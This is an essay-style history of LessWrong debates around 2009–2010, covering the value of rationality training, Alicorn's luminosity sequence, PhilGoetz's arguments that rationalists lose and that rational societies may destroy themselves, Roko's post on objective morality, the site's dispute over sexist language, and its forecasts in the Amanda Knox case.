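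Yvain changed his position somewhat after a commenter pointed out that the people who developed evidence-based medicine, which tests treatments statistically instead of trusting clinical experience, were surely x-rationalists. He accepted that training in statistics and common biases could improve performance in some fields by 10–20%, with most of the gain in the first year. He gave even odds that a year of weekly classes would raise a person's income by 10%, but said he would give similar odds to other self-improvement courses. He remained doubtful about the larger ambition of making someone rational about everything, though he valued it for its philosophical interest and its benefits to society.

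Yudkowsky also wanted advice on akrasia to come from someone who had read the experimental psychology and understood in general terms why their own method worked. *Bad reasons for a rationalist to lose*, a reply to one of his late April posts, argued that reluctance to try less well-supported advice was damaging. It defended trying tricks that might help only some people, even without large trials or a deep theory behind them.

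### Is it all right to be irrational?

In *It's okay to be at least a little irrational*, posted on 12 April, Kaj Sotala wrote about splitting his donations between several charities. He knew the argument that if one charity does the most good with each dollar, a small donor should give it everything, but he had kept finding reasons why spreading the money was sensible. Then Yudkowsky wrote that donors should pay for good feelings and good results separately. Sotala said this let him admit he had been buying a good feeling. Once he no longer had to defend the habit, he sent all the money to one organisation.

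Yudkowsky wrote that he sat up and said "What on Earth?" aloud when he read this, but that he could follow the causes. Sotala had felt pressure to be rational and had resisted it by rationalising. He stopped rationalising when the pressure went away. A former Christian recognised the pattern, having once advised believers to read the Bible partly as sceptics so that the need to agree with it would not distort how they interpreted it.

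Nesov objected to calling irrationality okay. He agreed that people make many mistakes and should expect to make more, but thought this was a reason to correct a flattering self-image, not to approve of the mistakes. Another user answered that flattering self-images are useful, because people who achieve great things usually aim unrealistically high. Nesov replied that aiming for success isn't irrational if someone really can achieve it. They were partly arguing about different things, since Sotala had recommended admitting a fault, which requires neither a false belief nor complacency.

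Alicorn offered a more general scheme on 17 April in *Two-Tier Rationalism*. She borrowed it from ethics, where some consequentialists separate the standard that makes an act right from the rules people should live by. Nobody can calculate the best outcome of every act, and trying to can make a person worse at producing good outcomes. So the ideal stays on the top tier, and people follow lower-tier habits and rules that serve the ideal better than direct calculation would. Alicorn suggested treating rationality the same way. On this view, Sotala's leniency towards himself could be a good lower-tier rule, even though a perfect reasoner wouldn't need it.

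Alicorn thought Yudkowsky had already proposed something similar. Three days earlier he had imagined a country of rationalists under attack by barbarians. Each citizen would rather someone else fought, but all of them are safer if they agree to a draft lottery and the losers go to war. Yudkowsky denied that going to war after losing the lottery was second-tier. He thought a good decision theory should recommend it directly, much as paying Omega follows from a policy chosen in advance. He allowed that people too weak to keep the agreement might vote beforehand for a way to enforce it, and that this would be closer to what Alicorn meant.

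On 25 April, nine days after starting the site's welcome thread, MBlume posted *Instrumental vs. Epistemic*, about advice that seems to set achieving your goals (instrumental rationality) against having accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality). For example, a man going to a club might hear that he must believe he is the most attractive person there, despite all his experience to the contrary. MBlume thought the advice worked because posture and tone of voice respond automatically to how a person sees himself. But an actor can get the same effect by imagining. MBlume had played Iago, the villain of *Othello*, without ever believing he was Iago, and he didn't count this as self-deception.

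*Cached Selves* gives some reason to doubt that the two stay so separate. One of its remedies, "positive hypocrisy", is to act like the person you wish you were in the hope of becoming that person. An actor can attribute his lines to the script, but a man bluffing in a club has no such obvious reminder that he was pretending. In the comments on Sotala's post, one user argued that people who are comfortable with lying can see the truth more clearly, because they don't need to believe whatever is convenient to say. Another raised a similar worry, replying that this fails if they later forget which of their statements were lies.

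### Luminosity

Alicorn published her main work on self-knowledge between 17 March and 6 April 2010, as a sequence of eight posts with an introduction, *Living Luminously*. She took the word "luminosity" from the philosopher Timothy Williamson but changed its meaning. For her, a mental state, such as an emotion, a belief or a memory, is luminous if you have it and know that you have it. Her recommended background reading included one LessWrong post from 2009, Yvain's *Generalizing From One Example*, about how people wrongly assume that other minds work like their own.

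She claimed that this awareness had helped her manage her mood and reduce her akrasia. She said her later behaviour confirmed her conclusions about herself most of the time, and she did not rely on her impression of being right. She also warned that her results might not be typical.

She wrote that the most basic step is to correlate affect (how you feel), behaviour (what you do) and circumstance (what is going on around you). Suppose that someone often snaps at a colleague and has concluded that the colleague is annoying. For two weeks they write down each bout of irritation, what they said or did, the time, who they were with and when they last ate. They find that they are just as short with everybody else before lunch, and that they get on well with the colleague in the afternoon. Hunger now looks like a better explanation, which they can test by eating earlier and seeing whether the mornings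 improve.

Other posts in the sequence build on this. Alicorn advised readers to label their thoughts and record them outside their heads, because thoughts are slippery. She suggested handling inner conflicts by imagining yourself as several agents who disagree. The last post is about testing the resulting models of yourself.

One reader said that introspection can't be scientific, because nobody else can observe it. Another replied that the models people build from it can be written down, and that they predict behaviour others can see. This answers part of the objection, though someone who expects to be calmer after an early lunch may well be calmer because they expect it. Someone else thought the approach was cognitive behavioural therapy under a new name, and one newcomer thought the introduction looked like the work of a "weird self-help cult". In June, Alicorn added *Seven Shiny Stories*,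 which gives fictional examples of the techniques, and several readers told her it made the sequence much clearer. The word "luminosity" has mostly dropped out of use. LessWrong now describes it as Alicorn's term for reflective awareness and notes that newer posts tend to use "introspection".

Salamon moved from writing about these skills to teaching them. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that develops rationality training and teaches it at workshops and summer camps. CFAR stopped running its standard workshops around 2020. In September 2025 she announced that it would try them again, with pilots in November 2025 and January 2026.

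## What did the writers disagree about?

In April 2009 the site's writers argued over whether studying rationality did any good. In June, PhilGoetz argued in *Rationalists lose when others choose* that being rational could harm people who need somebody else to pick them, such as job applicants and suitors. He took rationality to mean maximising your own expected utility, which is how much you value each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is. He argued that employers and lovers would rather have someone who is irrationally biased towards their interests, which makes rational people less desirable in at least this respect.

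One of PhilGoetz's examples was a security clearance. He argued that someone who loves their country emotionally is a safer choice than someone who loves it for good reasons, because the second person may change sides after learning one new fact. Such biases are hard to see from outside, but an article in *Science* that May described using brain scans to measure how people make decisions, and PhilGoetz expected scans to show how altruistic a person is. Powerful people could then reward those who served them, or those who agreed to rewrite their own goals. He thought that an agent working only for somebody else's goals was no longer an agent but "just a subroutine".

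Many commenters objected to the word "selfish" in PhilGoetz's original phrase "optimizing expected selfish utility", because people can value other people's welfare as well as their own. They argued that two lovers who care about each other would each want the other to be more rational, and so better at looking after them both. PhilGoetz replied that by "selfish" he only meant that the utility function was the agent's own. He deleted the word and said he greatly regretted using it. He then asked readers to compare two people who make decisions the same way, except that one gives extra weight to the reader's interests. He argued that readers would pick that one, however kind the other was.

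Another commenter denied that rational people are unreliable. Someone who judges each act separately won't take revenge, because the harm is already done, so enemies have nothing to fear from them. But someone who chooses a whole strategy, as in the solution to counterfactual mugging, will keep promises and carry out threats, and anyone who can examine their reasoning can count on it. Yudkowsky added that an agent following his own unpublished theory would take revenge if it expected the other side to simulate it correctly. PhilGoetz answered that a brain scan would show the bias but not the reasoning.

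PhilGoetz's comparison of the two candidates is sound, but it is about what they value. An employer would still want a devoted worker to be rational, because a devoted but incompetent one isn't much help. PhilGoetz came close to granting this when he said he didn't mind if readers called the pressure a selection for altruistic values instead of for bias. His remaining worry, that powerful people shape everyone else's goals, could hold even if rationalists don't lose.

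### Could rational people destroy the world?

On 6 August PhilGoetz posted *Exterminating life is rational*. He argued that a society of rational people may inevitably wipe itself out, even if nobody wants to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who tested the first atomic bomb accepted a small risk of destroying the world. According to a book by Ed Regis, some of them had put the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million.
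2. The risk was worth taking for them. A burning atmosphere would have cost each of them about 30 more years of life. Being killed in the war would have cost them the same, and was far more likely.
3. Technology will keep offering such bargains, because weapons often arrive before the defences against them. If somebody takes a three-in-a-million risk once a century, life lasts about 33 million years on average. If the pace of events also doubles every hundred years, it lasts about 2,000.
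4. People take such risks in peacetime too. A rational agent should accept almost a 1% chance of destruction in return for 1% more utility, so it will accept tiny chances for small comforts, such as better video-game graphics.

PhilGoetz looked for ways out and rejected them all. He argued that spreading through space wouldn't be enough, because nobody can flee faster than light, while the pace of dangerous inventions might grow exponentially. People who lived for millions of years would have more to lose, but also more to gain, and they would give little weight to a distant future they couldn't predict. Caring about others wouldn't help either, because they also enjoy the benefits, such as better graphics. He asked readers to suggest anything he had missed.

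The most damaging replies objected to the second step, which counts only the years that the decision-makers themselves would lose and leaves out their children and grandchildren. If the decision-makers valued humanity's future a thousand times as much as their own remaining lives, a three-in-a-million chance of losing it would matter as much to them as a 0.3% chance of their own deaths. They might still accept that risk to win a war, but they would be very unlikely to accept it for a better graphics card.

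PhilGoetz had tried to answer this reply in advance. He wrote that even the most moral people don't count benefits to future people in their utility functions, and that selfish agents would outcompete unselfish ones anyway. A commenter answered that evolution rewards having surviving offspring, which doesn't necessarily require selfishness. PhilGoetz later wrote that he had changed his mind about his first claim. Without it, the argument depends much more on his claims about evolution and discounting the future.

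He also posed his own problem. Omega offers you an endless deck in which half the cards have a star, a tenth have a skull, and the rest do nothing. Each star doubles your utility for the rest of your life, and a skull kills you. If death counts as zero, each draw multiplies your expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4, so to maximise it you should always draw again. But your chance of surviving fifty draws is only about 0.5%. PhilGoetz wondered whether the real mistake was maximising expected utility.

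One commenter replied that utility might have an upper limit, in which case Omega could not double the value of a life already more than halfway from death to that limit. A second commenter thought people balk because they imagine doubling something like money, which matters less the more of it you have. This commenter argued that a true doubling of utility would, by definition, justify the risk.

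### Roko on objective morality

PhilGoetz took people's values as given, but Roko, whose July 2010 post became notorious as "Roko's basilisk", asked whether any values could be objectively right. His post of 11 June 2009, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality*, summarises Joshua Greene's 2002 Princeton dissertation of the same name and quotes it at length. The post has the highest score of any LessWrong post from that month.

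Greene argued that there are no moral facts and used psychology to explain why there seem to be. One of his examples, from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear it immediately say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another reason, and finally say they can't explain it but just know. Greene concluded that they judged first and looked for reasons afterwards. He thought people experience wrongness as a property of the act, the way solubility is a property of a substance, when it really depends on human psychology. He wanted public debate to stop treating moral claims as facts and to use a utilitarian framework.

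Roko also argued that because our moral instincts evolved, and evolution produces messes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched one simple principle, such as the golden rule. He compared this to the orbits of the planets being in proportion to the first nine prime numbers. This argument had finally convinced him to give up looking for an objective ethics. One commenter pointed out that the orbits do obey a simple law, in which the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius.

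SilasBarta objected that people who have never had to defend a belief will defend it badly and keep it anyway, and that most people would do no better if a well-prepared sceptic asked how they knew the earth was round. dclayh thought the story was rigged because it specified a happy ending. If the brother and sister had played Russian roulette and survived, dclayh argued, everyone could say what was wrong with it, and their luck would be irrelevant.

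conchis replied to SilasBarta that Greene had not used the story to prove that morality isn't objective. He had argued for that separately, on philosophical grounds, and used the psychology to explain how people came to think otherwise. conchis said that it was Roko who had gone straight from one to the other. Roko agreed that he should distinguish his own claims from Greene's more clearly.

Yudkowsky had already addressed the claim that moral intuitions are unfounded because they evolved, in his 2008 essay *Could Anything Be Right?*. Someone who distrusts their moral intuitions for this reason is relying on another intuition, that evolution is a poor source of morality, and evolution produced that one too. Rejecting everything that evolved would mean rejecting the whole brain. This doesn't establish that there are moral facts, but it does mean that Roko's argument works mainly against people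 who expect human instincts to fit a single simple rule, and someone can believe in objective morality without expecting that.

### Sexist language

The writers argued about sexism on LessWrong itself. In July 2009 Alicorn, who believed she was the site's most active female poster, published *Sayeth the Girl*. She wrote that feminism wasn't her pet subject, but that nobody else seemed to want the job of objecting. She asked for help in reducing comments that casually treated women as objects rather than autonomous people. She also asked for less fawning over pickup artists, who teach men how to seduce women and who, in her view, had become famous by manipulating them. If people had to praise one, she wanted them to choose someone whose methods didn't depersonalise women, and to say so. She also wanted more care with pronouns and generalisations, and more attention to men's advantages.

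A user who had often written about pickup artists replied at length and agreed with most of these requests. The user wanted definitions of "manipulation" and "privilege", and thought readers should also pay attention to unfair advantages that women have. The user mainly complained that Alicorn had drawn a skewed picture of the site, with "the guys" on one side and offended women on the other. Men had supported her every time she objected. When one commenter made sweeping claims about women, pjeby and ciphergoth had criticised him. The user had also posted several criticisms of the pickup community, including that some of its practices were unethical.

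This was a fair correction to Alicorn's tone, but it didn't address her main request. She had acknowledged her supporters, but complained that they usually spoke up only after she or someone else had objected, and that offensive comments still got upvotes.

Roko feared that LessWrong would split into feminist and "masculinist" factions that turned every later debate into a proxy war. He said he would delete his account and come back under a new name, recommended that Alicorn and pjeby do the same, and asked everyone to drop the subject. He wrote that a 95% male community that reasoned well was worth more to the world than an 80% male one crippled by a feud. Someone asked why they couldn't have an 80% male community that reasoned well about this too. Alicorn refused to change her name because she used it everywhere online and stood by what she had written.

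Roko had also described Alicorn's brain as a collection of mechanisms shaped by evolution, as an example of how useful objectification could be. A commenter replied that everyone on the site already accepted that minds are physical systems, so feminists must mean something else by "objectification".

Four other writers responded with posts. orthonormal asked readers to look at the dispute as an outsider would, since a group can share a blind spot. Yudkowsky suspected that what people called objectification was often the feeling that a speaker was addressing a closed group that didn't include them. Yvain thought people were fighting over feminism as a whole when they should have been judging particular cases. Wei Dai proposed that offending people means implying that they have, or should have, low status. Yudkowsky's explanation is the most useful in practice, because a writer can address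 women as well as men without first settling what objectification is.

Women made up 3% of respondents to Yvain's survey that spring and 8.4% of respondents to his next one, *2011 Survey Results*. The rise can't be credited to the dispute, because the 3% was only five women and the readership had largely changed by 2011. About 72% of the 2011 respondents had arrived since the Overcoming Bias days, and 18% of all respondents that year had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

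### The Amanda Knox posts

In *You Be the Jury*, posted on 9 December, komponisto gave readers a real case to practise on. An Italian court had just convicted the American student Amanda Knox and her boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito, of murdering Knox's housemate, Meredith Kercher. (Italy's highest court cleared them both for good in 2015.) Another court had already convicted a third person, Rudy Guede. Komponisto linked to websites arguing for and against Knox's guilt and asked readers for the probability that each of the three was guilty. He kept his own opinion to himself and asked readers to guess how close theirs would be to it.

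Yvain calculated that the average estimate of Knox's probability of guilt was 35%. A few days later, in *The Amanda Knox Test*, komponisto put it at about 0.1%, hardly more than the chance that someone like Knox would commit a murder in any given year. He put Guede's probability of guilt at 99.9% or higher.

komponisto argued that investigators should start with the body and work outwards, because physical traces become weaker and easier to misread further from the crime. Guede's DNA was on and inside Kercher's body, and he had fled the country. Nothing comparable in the room pointed to Knox or Sollecito. komponisto dismissed the two main pieces of physical evidence against them, a trace of Sollecito's DNA on a bra clasp and a minute amount of Kercher's on a knife from his flat. He argued that Guede's guilt already explained the death and that no evidence linked Guede to the other two, so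 investigators had to assume an unlikely conspiracy to suspect them.

komponisto called the rest of the case noise, including Knox's changing statements and a phone call to Kercher that lasted only three seconds. He guessed that human intuition about suspicious behaviour could at best pick one culprit out of about a hundred people, which is six or seven bits of information. DNA can pick one out of everyone alive, which takes more than thirty. It made no sense to let the weaker instrument overrule the stronger.

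Commenters challenged the numbers more than the conclusion. One pointed out that, since somebody had killed Kercher, komponisto should have started from the chance that a murdered person's housemate did it, which the commenter guessed was about 10%. The physical evidence lowers that chance, but not necessarily to the rate for people in general. If the evidence was, say, twenty times as likely if Knox was innocent as if she was guilty, the 10% would fall to about 0.6%, which is low but still several times komponisto's figure. Another commenter said that anyone who gave odds of 999 to 1 after reading two biased websites would be wrong more than once in a thousand such cases.

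komponisto revised the post. He put Knox's probability of guilt at around 1%, or 10% at most, and Guede's at 99%. He admitted that he hadn't properly considered his own overconfidence, and that his extreme figures had distracted readers from the argument.

Early in 2010 Rolf Nelson replied with *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox (long)*. He believed Knox was guilty, but set out to show only that komponisto's post was misleading, and disputed four statements from one paragraph of it. He said the DNA on the clasp really was Sollecito's, the sample on the knife was larger than komponisto had claimed, and komponisto was wrong to say nobody but Guede had left incriminating DNA. He also said the clasp and the knife were far from the only physical evidence, and listed bloody footprints, mixed blood samples, a staged break-in and signs of cleaning.

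At one point Nelson's post had a score of −10 and komponisto's had 29. Commenters complained that Nelson had repeated points from about 700 earlier comments without mentioning the replies to them. They had already discussed, for example, news reports that police had mishandled the clasp and that it carried DNA from three unidentified people. Others disliked that his title named an opponent. One reader who hadn't followed the case thought that both posts were one-sided, and that Nelson's main mistake was to argue carelessly against a majority. A commenter had also said in April that voters were harder on careless dissent.

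### After the acquittal

An appeal court freed Knox and Sollecito on 3 October 2011, after independent experts had criticised the DNA evidence. Later that month gwern collected the old forecasts in *Amanda Knox: post mortem* and asked people how their views had changed. His list has 55 estimates for Knox, with a mean of 27% and a median of 20%. Eight were above 50%, and the highest was 99%. The list includes komponisto's own estimate and some that people gave after reading his argument, which may be why its mean is lower than Yvain's 35%. Yudkowsky objected to being listed at 15%. He had meant that anyone above 15% was trusting authority far too much, and his own figure was below 1%.

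komponisto now thought he had been wrong to lower his confidence. He had followed the case more closely than most readers, so he should have been surer than they were, while 90% confidence in Knox's innocence was reasonable for someone who had read two websites for ten minutes.

Italy's highest court annulled the acquittal in 2013, and a court in Florence convicted both defendants again in January 2014. On 27 March 2015 the highest court overturned those convictions and ended the case. Anyone who scored the forecasts by the latest verdict would have had to reverse the scores three times.

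The final acquittal vindicates the readers who thought the prosecution had failed to prove its case. They include most of those who gave Knox a substantial chance of being guilty, since a juror who puts guilt at 35% should vote to acquit. The acquittal is weaker evidence about what happened in the house. The experts' criticism of the DNA evidence is a better reason to think the low estimates of her guilt were right.

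One case also can't show who was well calibrated. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the truth, so lower scores are better. If Knox was innocent, a 50% forecast of guilt scores 0.25, 20% scores 0.04 and 1% scores 0.0001. The rule clearly separates the first two, but komponisto's 0.1% and his revised 1% get almost the same score. Telling those apart would take hundreds of similar cases. Morendil, who had said 50%, wrote in 2011 that they would never know for sure. The exercise had got him interested in forecasting, and he had since taken up calibration tests and prediction markets.
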